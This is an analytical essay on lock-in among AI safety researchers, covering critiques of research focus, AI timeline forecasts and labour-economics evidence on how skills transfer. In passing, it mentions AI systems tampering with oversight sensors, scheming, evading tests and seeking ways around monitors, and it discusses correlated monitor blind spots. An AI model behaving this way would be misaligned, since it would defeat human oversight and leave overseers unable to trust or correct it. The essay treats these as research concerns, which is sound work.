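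Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, sees that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She can't see where to begin, so she goes back to something easier and finds a justification afterwards. Wentworth thinks companies choose safety experts in a similar way, with a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly preferring the expert whose views allow it.

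If Wentworth is right, longer timelines wouldn't change the field's focus, because short timelines didn't cause it. However, he accepts that the easy problems might be the right ones, so his selection story shows only that a research area's popularity is poor evidence of its value. He also assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments.

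Researchers have several replies, and Wentworth himself lists some as rationalisations. One is that solving an easier version of a problem is useful partial progress. Another is that experiments can make the next few generations of AI safe enough to help with the harder problems. This second reply depends on the dominant scenario, since it assumes AI will become a capable researcher before it becomes too dangerous to use. Google DeepMind's plan implies a third, that an imperfect safeguard ready in time is better than a rigorous one that comes too late.

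Wentworth expects anyone who loses one of these arguments to find another. That may be true of some people, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong, and theorists have their own motives for thinking they have found the real problem. It is more useful to ask whether experiments ever run into the hard parts, and sometimes they do. The Anthropic fellows who trained one model on numbers generated by another showed that careful filtering, an obvious safeguard, could fail. Theirs was the kind of quick, tangible project that Bob might have chosen.

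Wentworth blames the field's direction largely on recruiting undergraduates through effective altruism clubs, and he wants people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc. He has tried training others and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. ARENA attracts some people with this ability, but it teaches them to experiment on language models. Wentworth would rather they formed a largely separate community around the hard problems. If he is right, the physicist and the field both lose a scarce skill when she lets her mathematics lapse, regardless of how soon powerful AI arrives.

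### The charge that safety research becomes product safety

A different complaint is that researchers start from a reasonable fear of superintelligence, project it onto today's models, and end up doing something else.

Part of this complaint concerns evidence. A researcher gives a model a scenario with conflicting instructions, the model acts on one of them, and the researcher reports this as a sign of deception or self-preservation. But the model may simply have reasoned its way through the scenario. A system can fail to do what its developers trained it to do without having aims of its own, and critics say current models are too inconsistent to scheme over long periods.

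That last point is now somewhat weaker. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the best public models can complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. It also makes sense to build tests for scheming before models are good at it, because afterwards the models may be able to evade the tests. Still, researchers need better experiments, because one that can't distinguish a model with a goal from a model playing a part is weak evidence for either.

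The other part of the complaint concerns money. To sell their models, companies have to test and monitor them anyway. Donors who pay for this work are a little like people who worry about dangerous self-driving cars and so make the current ones safer, which gets more of them onto the road sooner. Safer language models attract more customers, whose payments help fund more powerful models.

One reply is that the same work can serve both purposes. A monitor that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files might also stop one from sabotaging an experiment. Even if the complaint is correct, it bears more on who should pay for the work than on what people should learn. Where companies will pay for evaluations, donors can fund work that companies won't, such as theory. This would be a reason to support a more varied field even if everyone agreed on timelines.

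Commercial demand also affects lock-in. If powerful AI took thirty years to arrive, companies would still need people to test their products, so the physicist could keep her job long after the original reason for her training had weakened. That would be good for her, but it would also make her less likely to leave.

### Where timelines stood in late 2026

The AI Futures Project regularly publishes its forecast dates, explains why they change, and has moved them both earlier and later. The dates refer to different milestones, so comparing them requires some care. A superhuman coder is slightly more capable than the automated coder described earlier. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather have AI do all its research than have the best human researchers do it without AI.

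| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, with *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | Lifland: median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: median late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: median mid 2028; Lifland: mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
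| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: likely in 2027 |

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how superhuman AI might arrive. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, though their medians were somewhat later. By December, Lifland had made his forecast about two years later, even though he was now forecasting an easier milestone. Progress in 2025 was also slower than others had expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought models might be able to do eight-hour programming tasks by August, but that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical trend, with no very large jumps.

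The dates then moved earlier again. Both forecasters rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo now expected this horizon to double every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, where both had previously assumed 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder, from succeeding 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years to doing so on tasks that take one year. At one doubling every four months, that change alone makes his date about six months earlier.

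Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared events with the group's original scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the estimate was 70% to 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

Then METR published its report on Anthropic. From it, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. The group now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately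 slows development, so they leave out the pause that the group is calling for.

A revision this large based on one report might not last. No speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times would have surprised METR, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although the comparison is rough because METR used a new and harder set of tasks.

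The trend looks fairly solid. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be as short as 12 or as long as 62. At the current pace, an error of that size equals only about four months of progress.

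It is less clear what the trend measures. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful.

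Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work were growing as fast as those on the benchmark, real work would be only about a year and a half behind. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the delay could be considerably longer.

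Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. Even if AI found a drug in a week, the clinical trial would still take years. They also doubt that AI is close to doing open-ended research. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

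### How likely each surprise is

Halstead deliberately made his August forecast less confident than his model's. He gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, 20% for the following five years, and 20% for later.

In the first case, AI takes over most of the programming in the physicist's experiments within about two years of the end of her extended fellowship. In the last, she has at least six and a half years of work before that happens, and by then the models she trained on are long out of use. Only the middle case, at 20%, gives her several years of running experiments herself and also brings powerful AI soon enough for present models to be a good guide to it. She might still have to choose the experiments for an automated coder, so the first case wouldn't make all her skills worthless. But the November forecasts make that case more likely than it was in August.

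Transformative AI is now more likely to come surprisingly early than surprisingly late. Even so, Naam's figures, the possibility of a deliberate slowdown and the bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe are all reasons not to rule out longer timelines. A 10% to 25% chance that AI will not have transformed the world by 2035 seems reasonable, though this is a judgement, not the output of a model.

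The forecasts are less informative about threat models. If AI begins to design its successors, today's interpretability tools may become obsolete sooner than the physicist expects. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, alignment is only one of several defences that society needs, and the most neglected is resilience, the ability to absorb harm when something goes wrong. AI could then take over the physicist's experiments in 2028 while hospitals and governments still needed help for decades. She would face two of the surprises at once, and timelines would not have lengthened enough for a new theorist to become useful.

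Premise 5 therefore holds, but mainly because AI may take over the experimental work. A funder who trains more theorists only as insurance against long timelines is preparing for the less likely of these two possibilities.

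## Which skills carry over when the scenario changes

If AI takes over her experiments, or the main danger turns out not to be misalignment, the physicist will need other work. Under Premise 3, much of what she has learned would then be worth little. Labour economists have spent sixty years studying the similar question of how much of a worker's skill remains useful in a new job.

### General and specific training

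Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, divided on-the-job training into general training, which raises a worker's output at many firms, and specific training, which raises it more at the firm that provides it. A machinist trained in the army, for example, can use the skill in a steel or aircraft firm. Completely specific training raises output only at the firm that provides it. An astronaut's training comes close to this, because civilian employers have little use for it. Most training is a mixture, which Becker treated as the sum of a general part and a completely specific part.

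Workers pay for general training by accepting low wages while they learn, because a firm that paid for it would lose its money when a rival hired the trained worker. With specific training, both sides lose if the worker leaves, so they share the cost. The US armed forces were an exception because they paid for skills that civilian employers also wanted. Well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training from the military.

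Donors who pay for AI safety training are in a similar position, because the skills that best protect the field against lock-in also make it easiest for people to leave. If the physicist's skills are general, she can take them to a different safety problem or to a company that wants a faster chatbot.

Becker noted that whether a skill is specific depends on the market as well as on the training. A skill that only one employer wants is specific in practice, however general it looks. Only a handful of small groups work mainly on AI safety theory. A mathematician who spent four years on agent foundations would keep her general mathematics, but very few employers would pay for the other skills she gained. Training more theorists could therefore leave some people more locked in than the physicist.

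### The same skills with different weights

Skills that are useful at only one firm are hard to find. Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, remarked that economists who need an example tend to fall back on knowing where the restrooms are. He proposed that every skill is general, but that jobs differ in how much they use each one. Managers at a tax-software start-up he knew of had to understand tax law, economics and Java programming. Many firms want one or two of these skills, but hardly any want all three in the same proportions, so a manager who leaves will probably end up in a job that doesn't use part of what she knows.

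With two skills, A and B, a worker's value in a job is

value = λA + (1 − λ)B

where λ is the weight that the job gives to skill A. Suppose A is running experiments on language models and B is mathematics. A job in evaluations gives A a weight of 0.9, and a job in theory gives it 0.3. Three researchers each have 120 points of skill, divided differently.

| Researcher | Experiments | Mathematics | Value in evaluations | Value in theory | Loss from moving |
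|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 20 | 92 | 44 | 48 |
| Mixed | 80 | 40 | 76 | 52 | 24 |
| Even | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The loss is the difference between the two jobs' weights multiplied by the difference between the researcher's two skills. For the mixed researcher, that is 0.6 × 40, or 24. She loses this much without forgetting anything, because the theory job makes less use of what she is best at.

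A large loss doesn't show that somebody trained badly. In this example, an even split is the best choice only if the chance of having to move is above two thirds. Someone who thinks she has a 40% chance of needing to move should still train narrowly, if she cares only about her own expected output. (Lazear assumes that each further point of a skill costs more to learn than the last, which in practice stops people from putting everything into one.)

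In Lazear's model, people who expect to stay in their jobs train more narrowly, so they lose more if they have to move. Researchers who are sure of the dominant scenario would probably do the same. The loss is also larger when the first job values an unusual mix of skills, which Lazear thought likely in new industries, and smaller when many other jobs are available. AI safety is a new field with an unusual mix of skills. Machine-learning jobs are plentiful, but most are outside safety.

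The loss from changing jobs depends heavily on how much the new work differs from the old. Lazear simulated workers who each had a 90% chance of staying in their first job. When the weights that jobs placed on two skills were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss for workers who moved equaled 30% of their earnings after the move. When every job used only one of the two skills, the loss was about 90% of those earnings. For the physicist, a new kind of neural network might change the weights slightly, while a job designing treaty inspections would change nearly all of them.

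### Distance between jobs

*How General is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2008) measures how much occupations differ in their tasks. It uses four German surveys, each of 30,000 employees, in which people reported which of 19 tasks they did at work, such as repairing, teaching or planning. Each of 64 occupations has a list of 19 numbers, the shares of its workers who did each task. The distance between two occupations is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 0 if the mix of tasks is the same and 1 if they have no tasks in common. Paper processing and printing were 0.002 apart, and the average distance was 0.24. The most distant move was between banking and unskilled construction work.

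Gathmann and Schönberg followed more than 100,000 workers through social security records from 1975 to 2001. People moved to similar occupations much more often than the sizes of the occupations would predict, and as they gained experience, they moved to occupations closer to the ones they left. When a university graduate lost a job after ten years, wages fell by an estimated 12.3% after a move to a similar occupation and 30.1% after a move to a distant one.

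Gathmann and Schönberg also estimated the sources of graduates' wage growth over their first ten years. In an earlier version of their paper, they attributed 46% of the growth due to skill to general experience, 40% to skill at particular tasks, and only 14% to skill tied to a single occupation. In the published version (2010), they estimated that task skills contributed up to 52% of overall wage growth. In *Human capital specificity*, Poletaev and Robinson found that the wage losses of US workers who had lost their jobs followed changes in their mix of skills more closely than changes of industry or occupation.

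This is encouraging for the physicist because it suggests that her job title matters less than her daily tasks. But a list of tasks leaves out the subject matter. Someone who tests language models and someone who tests vaccines both design experiments and analyse data, yet they would struggle to swap jobs. Wages are also an imperfect guide to which skills carry over, because the physicist could keep her whole salary by testing commercial products even if her work no longer reduced the main danger.

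### Six layers of skill

Specialised skills build on more general ones. Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2023), in *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems*, studied 120 skills across American occupations. Jobs that require programming are more likely to require mathematics than the other way round, so they inferred that programming builds on mathematics, which in turn builds on deductive reasoning. They relied on job requirements because the data did not track individuals as they learned. Specialised skills that build on general ones earn higher pay, but most of the extra pay depends on also having those general skills.

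What the physicist learned between ARENA and the end of her fellowship can be divided in the same spirit. One would expect the skills near the top of this list to travel furthest:

1. Programming and experimental design, such as writing code that others can rerun and noticing when a result comes from a flaw in the test.
2. Training and probing neural networks, whatever their design.
3. Facts about transformers, and about how current models behave.
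4. One method's tools. An example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal activity into pieces a person can interpret.
5. Beliefs about a particular threat model, such as the belief that a misaligned model might behave well only during tests.
6. Reputation and contacts, including the mentor who will vouch for her.

The next table rates how much of each layer's present value she would keep under five changes. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

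| Layer | AI arrives later, same technology | Different architecture | Danger from many interacting agents | Misuse or concentration of power | Bottleneck in policy or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, experimental design | Most | Most | Most | Some | Some |
| Training and probing networks | Most | Most | Some | Some | Little |
| Facts about transformers | Some | Little | Some | Little | Little |
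| One method's tools | Some | Some | Some | Some | Little |
| Beliefs about the threat | Most | Some | Little | Little | Most |
| Reputation and contacts | Some | Most | Some | Some | Some |

The expected order holds at the top of the table but not further down. Facts about transformers carry over less well overall than the three layers below them, which were expected to carry over less well. Beliefs about the threat carry over almost completely in two columns but are nearly useless in two others.

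### When only the date changes

If AI arrived later but still resembled today's language models, the physicist would keep most of what she knows. She would mainly lose her knowledge of particular models, and even some of that can carry over. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) transferred a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that affects whether a model declines a request, from one model to another. This required only a mathematical map between the two models, fitted using a few unlabeled prompts. The paper tested 110 pairs of models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

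This kind of linear map provably works when the two models correspond linearly on the data the map covers. That result is reassuring for models from the same period, but much less so for a model from 2040.

This column may also describe an unlikely future. One reason powerful AI might come late is that language models turn out to be poor at learning new things, and companies have to invent something else. The delay would then come with a new architecture, and the physicist would have to consider the first two columns together.

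### When the architecture changes

Some interpretability techniques developed for transformers also work on recurrent networks. A transformer can use all the preceding text each time it produces a word, while a recurrent network keeps a running summary that it updates as it processes the text. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three transformer techniques on recurrent language models: steering a model by adding a vector to its internal activity, reading off predictions that were still forming in its middle layers, and recovering correct answers from models they had trained to give false ones. Most of this worked, and using the running summary improved some of the techniques.

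Text diffusion models are a bigger departure because they start with a block of random words and revise the whole block repeatedly. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied one such model from Google DeepMind in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* At first it seemed much harder to follow than an ordinary model, because its longest chain of computation with nothing readable in it was 28.6 times as long as in the corresponding Gemma 4 model. They then used the logit lens, a tool from 2020 that translates internal activity into the words it most resembles, to reduce what passed between revisions to a few likely words at each position. This didn't make the model perform worse, and treating those words as readable brought that ratio down to 1.1.

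Engels and colleagues found a new behavior in which the model could reason out of order, with later words influencing earlier ones. Researchers will need new methods to trace how it does this. The team also warns that other models may be harder to read, for instance if developers train them differently.

The study is evidence about people's skills as well as their tools, because two of the researchers, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, had earlier worked on circuits and other mechanisms inside transformers. It was a fairly easy test, though, because DiffusionGemma is adapted from Gemma 4 and still contains a transformer.

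Sparse autoencoders have also carried over to diffusion language models. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained them on these models and found that the extracted features were often better for steering than the equivalent features in ordinary language models.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Many techniques use a model's next word to indicate what it is about to do, but a diffusion model doesn't produce one word at a time. Tools can be less reliable even on some transformers. Many modern language models are "mixtures of experts", in which a router sends each input to a few of the model's many small sub-networks. Researchers often replace part of a model's internal activity to see how the output changes. In a mixture of experts, the replacement can also change which sub-networks the later layers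 use, so it is hard to tell what caused the result. Anyone who learned this technique on older models would have to relearn part of it even if the dominant scenario hadn't changed.

The history that Barez and colleagues recount is more favourable to the general layers. In the early 1990s, researchers were turning recurrent networks into simple step-by-step machines, much as others now look for circuits in language models. Modern work on circuits began with image classifiers, and sparse autoencoders come from research on sparse coding that was under way in 1996. Researchers kept asking much the same questions as their tools changed with each architecture. Someone who learned in 2017 that a network can contain information without using it would still find that knowledge useful.

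This is why the table lists probing neural networks as "most" under a new architecture, one method's tools as "some" and facts about transformers as "little". But every system in these tests was a neural network that handled language. If powerful AI came from a very different kind of system, the second layer's rating could also fall to "little".

Contacts do well in this column because the same companies might well build the new systems. Transformer describes how safety research has moved from universities to AI companies, so the physicist's contacts probably work at a few firms. She will know people at the company that invents the new architecture if it is one of those firms, but she may know nobody if a university group or a new company invents it.

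### When the problem itself changes

The other three columns ask for a different kind of work, and the evidence for them is thinner.

If the danger came from many AI agents interacting, the whole system could fail even if each agent passed its tests. The physicist's training in experiments would help her study this, but her beliefs about the threat would help less, because she would be looking for one misaligned model when there might be none. Tools specific to one method would carry over to some extent on average, but this would vary by method. AI control already treats a model as one part of a system with monitors and limits around it, so its tools would carry over well, while a technique for reading the inside of a single model would be much less useful.

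People cause the harm on purpose in both misuse and concentration of power, but the two call for different skills. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon works the same way whether the model or its user has the bad intention, but it does not help against a government that uses AI to avoid elections.

Beliefs about the threat could even do harm if the scenario changes from misalignment to a developer seizing power. Someone worried about misalignment counts it as a success when a model reliably does what its developer wants. If the developer is the danger, that reliability makes the model more dangerous, and a researcher who didn't notice the change could make the problem worse by continuing to improve it.

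The bottleneck might instead be in policy or security. The physicist might have been right about the danger all along, but a law is missing, or protection against theft of the model. Her understanding of the threat would then keep most of its value, and it would be the main thing she brings to a government department.

Her programming would help with security but not much with legislation. Hosseinioun and colleagues class programming as a specialised skill, which few occupations need at a high level. It tops the physicist's list because the other items are even narrower. Negotiation is on a separate branch of their tree and builds on spoken expression, so someone who has spent two years getting better at experiments is no closer to it.

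Research experience might still be useful in jobs outside research. People who run training programmes report that AI safety organisations often get dozens of qualified applicants for a research post, but at most five for other posts, such as programme manager. Many of the unsuccessful applicants are competent but know too little about AI safety. The physicist would have that knowledge, but her fellowship wouldn't have tested whether she could manage people.

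A skill can also lose value because other people have solved the problem it was for. In robotics, gearboxes were once a serious obstacle, followed by motor power and processor speed, and more recently by batteries and machine vision. A gearbox expert would have become less important over that time without getting any worse at the job. A safety researcher could also become less important if the evaluations they worked on became routine.

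### How long the lost skills took to learn

Losing a skill matters less if it was quick to learn. ARENA covers transformers in a week, so if a new architecture made all of that material useless, a similar week-long course might teach the equivalent. Programming and experimental design take years to learn, and the physicist had already learned much of both in physics.

The physicist's feel for which experiments will work is the hardest skill to classify because it doesn't fit neatly into one layer. She would have built it up over two years, and it may be the most valuable thing she has. Part of it is general good sense about evidence, and part is familiarity with how current models behave, which would go out of date along with those models. Probably nobody, including her, could say how large each part is until she tried to work on something else.

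Premise 3 is therefore weak if only the technology changes and neural networks remain in use. It is much stronger if the field needs treaties, institutions or limits on governments. Even the shorter moves could set researchers back considerably, given the measured losses from changing field, which wage economics captures only partly.

### The transistor comparison

One critic of current safety research thinks studying today's language models may not help much with the first AI disaster to cause a trillion dollars of damage. On this view, the system responsible will probably combine many language models with other software, and developers will have plenty of chances to use one part to fix another's faults.

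The critic compares the field to researchers in the 1960s who had transistors but no computers and wanted to prepare for cyberattacks decades away. Transistors were what they had, so they would have tested those and found that they fail in extreme environments and that an attacker can physically interfere with them. These findings would have been correct but almost irrelevant to modern security, because engineers dealt with nearly all such faults in the transistor itself or with simple error correction in the layer just above it.

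The same critic gives several reasons to do the research anyway. There may not be much else for technical people to do yet, and some disasters could come from systems that look like today's. The field would also have skilled experimenters it could refocus on whatever came along. This last reason nearly contradicts premise 3.

One reply to the comparison is that people can read and check the human-written software in a composite system, so the misalignment that is hardest to deal with is more likely to be in the neural networks, which nobody can read. Much of the research on language models should also apply to any deep neural network trained by something like gradient descent, and some of it perhaps to other forms of machine learning. The work on recurrent and diffusion models supports this reply, at least for networks that process language.

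The comparison is also weak on error correction, which works well for transistors because their faults are mostly independent. Three monitors that each miss a dangerous action 10% of the time will all miss it once in a thousand cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. Anthropic's fellows found that hidden tendencies passed between models that shared a base model, which is one reason to take common faults seriously. A capable model might also look for ways around its monitors, which a transistor can't do.

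Even so, the reply only partly answers the objection. A composite system could be dangerous because of how its parts interact, and people who had studied only the parts might not anticipate the danger.

More importantly for lock-in, the comparison is about findings, while premise 3 is about people. An engineer who spent the 1960s breaking transistors would have learned how to design a test and how to think about failure, which would have been useful when computers came along. But she would have known nothing about software or passwords, and would have had to learn about them with everyone else. According to the table, the physicist would be in roughly the same position if the danger comes from many agents, with a head start in method but not in the subject.

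The critic assumed that transformative AI is at least five years away, and accepts that today's models would be a better guide if it were closer. With more time, findings about current models are more likely to go out of date, but researchers also have longer to learn something new. The physicist would be worst off if the timeline were short and the technology changed anyway, because she would have only months to replace much of what she knows.

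## What other sciences show about changing direction

Premise 4 is that moving people to other work is slow and costly. Even when skills carry over well, a researcher who moves has to find a new problem, new colleagues and an employer who believes she can do the new work. AI safety is too young to test this premise, but older sciences have changed direction often enough for economists to measure the effects on the people involved.

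### The pivot penalty

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, Nature, 2025) is the largest study. It measures how far a paper departs from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals the paper cites with those the author's papers cited over the previous three years. Pivot size is the distance between the two lists, calculated as Gathmann and Schönberg did for occupations. It is 0 if the mix of journals is the same and 1 if the new paper cites none of the earlier journals.

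Three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the range of pivot sizes. One had studied MERS, a related coronavirus, in Ethiopian camels, and made a pivot of 0.18. Another had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines and made a pivot of 0.51. The third had modelled urban crime and made a pivot of 0.95 by turning to forecasting the spread of the virus.

Hill and colleagues count a paper as a hit if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Among 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, 7.4% of those with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Papers with larger pivots were less likely to be hits in 93.5% of the 153 fields they tested, and in most fields the gap has widened over time. When a researcher enters a new broad field, pivot size typically rises from about 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance of a hit falls by about 40%.

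Some of this gap comes from differences between the researchers who change direction and those who don't. Researchers whose work is going badly may be more inclined to try something else, and they would have written fewer hits anyway. Comparing each person's papers only with their other papers removes any lasting difference between people. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, going from a pivot of 0 to a pivot of 1 lowered the chance of a hit by 7.5 percentage points across all researchers, but by only 4.1 points when comparing papers by the same researcher. The second figure is the better guide to what the physicist would lose, but it is an average. Pivot size explains less than 1% of the variation in which papers became hits, so many large moves went well.

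### When the old work loses its value

Researchers who choose to change direction can wait for a good opening, but those whose subject has collapsed can't. Hill and colleagues used retractions to study these forced moves. When a journal withdraws a paper, the people who were building on it have a reason to change direction that has little to do with their own ability. Hill and colleagues started from 13,455 retracted papers and identified researchers who had cited them before the retraction, excluding the papers' own authors. They compared these people with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. A much smaller version of the study covered psychologists who had repeatedly cited findings that other scientists later failed to reproduce.

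| What happened | Researchers affected | Change in pivot size | Change in chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction of a paper they had cited at least once | 164,988 | +0.025 | −0.4 points |
| Retraction of a paper they had cited more than once | 18,505 | +0.037 | −0.7 points |
| Failed replication of a paper they had cited repeatedly | 843 | +0.014 | −1.5 points |

Researchers who had relied more on a retracted paper moved further and lost more, as one would expect if moving causes the loss. Their loss was between four and five times what the comparison within careers would predict for the distance they moved. Forced moves may be that much worse than chosen ones. But a retraction can also waste a year of someone's work or make readers wary of a whole topic, and the estimate includes those losses in the effect of the pivot. Scaled up to a complete change of direction, the psychology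 figures would mean that the chance of a hit falls by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The retractions are therefore good evidence that changing direction does some harm, but they don't reliably show how much.

Staying put can also be a disadvantage, and the best evidence comes from AI research. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) compared scientists' work before and after the shift to deep learning, the method behind today's language models. It dates that shift to 2013. Afterward, scientists who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers, but those papers had lower citation impact, and the gap grew over the following decade. Impact kept rising the further scientists moved from their earlier work, but most moved only a moderate distance.

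This is the reverse of the pivot penalty, and it looks rather like lock-in. Part of it may be because a paper on a booming subject has more people around to cite it. Someone who took up neural networks in 2014 could also soon find courses, software and colleagues in the same position, whereas the physicist might have to move into a subject that hardly anyone teaches.

### The COVID-19 test

The pandemic is the closest parallel to a sudden change in what the world needs from researchers. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 from 2020. The papers were too new to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often earlier papers in the same journals had become hits. Demand was high, and COVID-19 papers got into better journals than other work. But the researchers who wrote them had usually moved further from their earlier work, and the penalty for those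 large pivots took away most of the advantage.

Scientists tried to make up for what they didn't know. COVID-19 papers had on average 1.5 more authors than was normal in their fields, an increase of 28%, and unusually many of those authors had never worked together before. Bigger teams and new colleagues were associated with higher impact. But larger pivots still did worse, regardless of team size, whether the colleagues were new, or whether the authors acknowledged a grant.

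The penalty was less widespread in COVID-19 work, though. Larger pivots were associated with worse results in about 60% of the fields with enough COVID-19 papers to test, compared with about 90% for other papers from the same year. The COVID-19 samples were smaller, so some of that difference is probably noise. In an emergency, researchers in some fields may also care less about where a contributor comes from.

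Hill and colleagues conclude that science needs a diverse stock of researchers. If people adapt poorly, a quick response to a surprise depends on having someone already working close to it, like the researcher with the camels. This reasoning supports the conclusion of the lock-in argument even if nobody chose the wrong specialism. However, it leaves out the cost of diversity, which includes paying for specialists whose subjects, unlike coronaviruses, never become urgent.

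Nature drew a different lesson. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that the journal's editorial said science should encourage and reward people who explore. That would help if the penalty comes from prejudice against outsiders, but much less if it comes from their knowing less.

### What citations leave out

Some of these doubts came up before the study appeared in Nature, when one evaluator assessed an earlier version, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the data but lists four concerns: the study said too little about the benefits of pivoting, the rewards might come late, journals' preferences might have changed, and fields might be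 a better basis for the measure than journals. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025), the evaluator also asks whether governments should encourage researchers to take on important but remote questions.

The published version partly addresses two of these concerns. The penalty is similar whether citations are counted over two, five or ten years, and it remains when the measure uses fields instead of journals. Journals' preferences are harder to rule out. Among about a million preprints, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest. The remaining third may have been worse papers, or editors may have been less willing to accept work from authors new to the field.

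For AI safety, the most important benefits of changing fields are ones that Hill and colleagues don't measure. They compare each paper with others in its own field and year, which is fair to small fields but doesn't show whether one field matters more than another. A specialist in a mild skin disease who moves to a deadly epidemic might write papers that are mediocre by the standards of epidemic research but save more lives than anything she did before. Their measure would still count her move as a loss. If moving makes a researcher 40% less likely to do outstanding work, but outstanding work on the new problem is worth twice as much, the expected value of her outstanding work still rises by 20%.

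Citations also depend on who knows whom. C. Brandon Ogbunu, an evolutionary biologist who helped write a paper on COVID-19 and American prisons, recalls a colleague wondering what the paper had to do with his expertise. In Undark's *The Many Perils of the ‘Pivot Penalty’* (2025), he argues that the penalty partly reflects professional networks and familiar names, though he accepts that learning a new field is hard and ought to be. But popularity among academics doesn't explain the whole penalty. Hill and colleagues found that when inventors moved further from their earlier work, their companies' share prices responded less on the day the patent was granted, and investors have little reason to care about an inventor's professional connections.

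The measure fits computer science particularly badly. Much of the field publishes in conference proceedings, and databases often treat each year's proceedings as a new journal, so researchers can appear to pivot when they haven't. Among the fields where bigger pivots went with more hits, the three largest are all in computing, and Hill and colleagues suspect the way proceedings are recorded is the reason. Larger computing fields show the usual penalty. The measure could also miss an evaluation that leads a company to delay a dangerous model, because it might never become a paper.

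### What it takes to get people to move

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines what it takes to get scientists to change direction, rather than what happens to those who do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets money aside for topics it wants scientists to study, often because it has no active grants on them. Myers looked at which of roughly 140,000 scientists applied for this money. A funder who wanted more AI safety theory could set money aside in the same way.

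The scientists who responded to funding for new topics were mostly those already doing something very similar. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money offered made much less difference.

Myers estimated that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at an extra $1 million a year.

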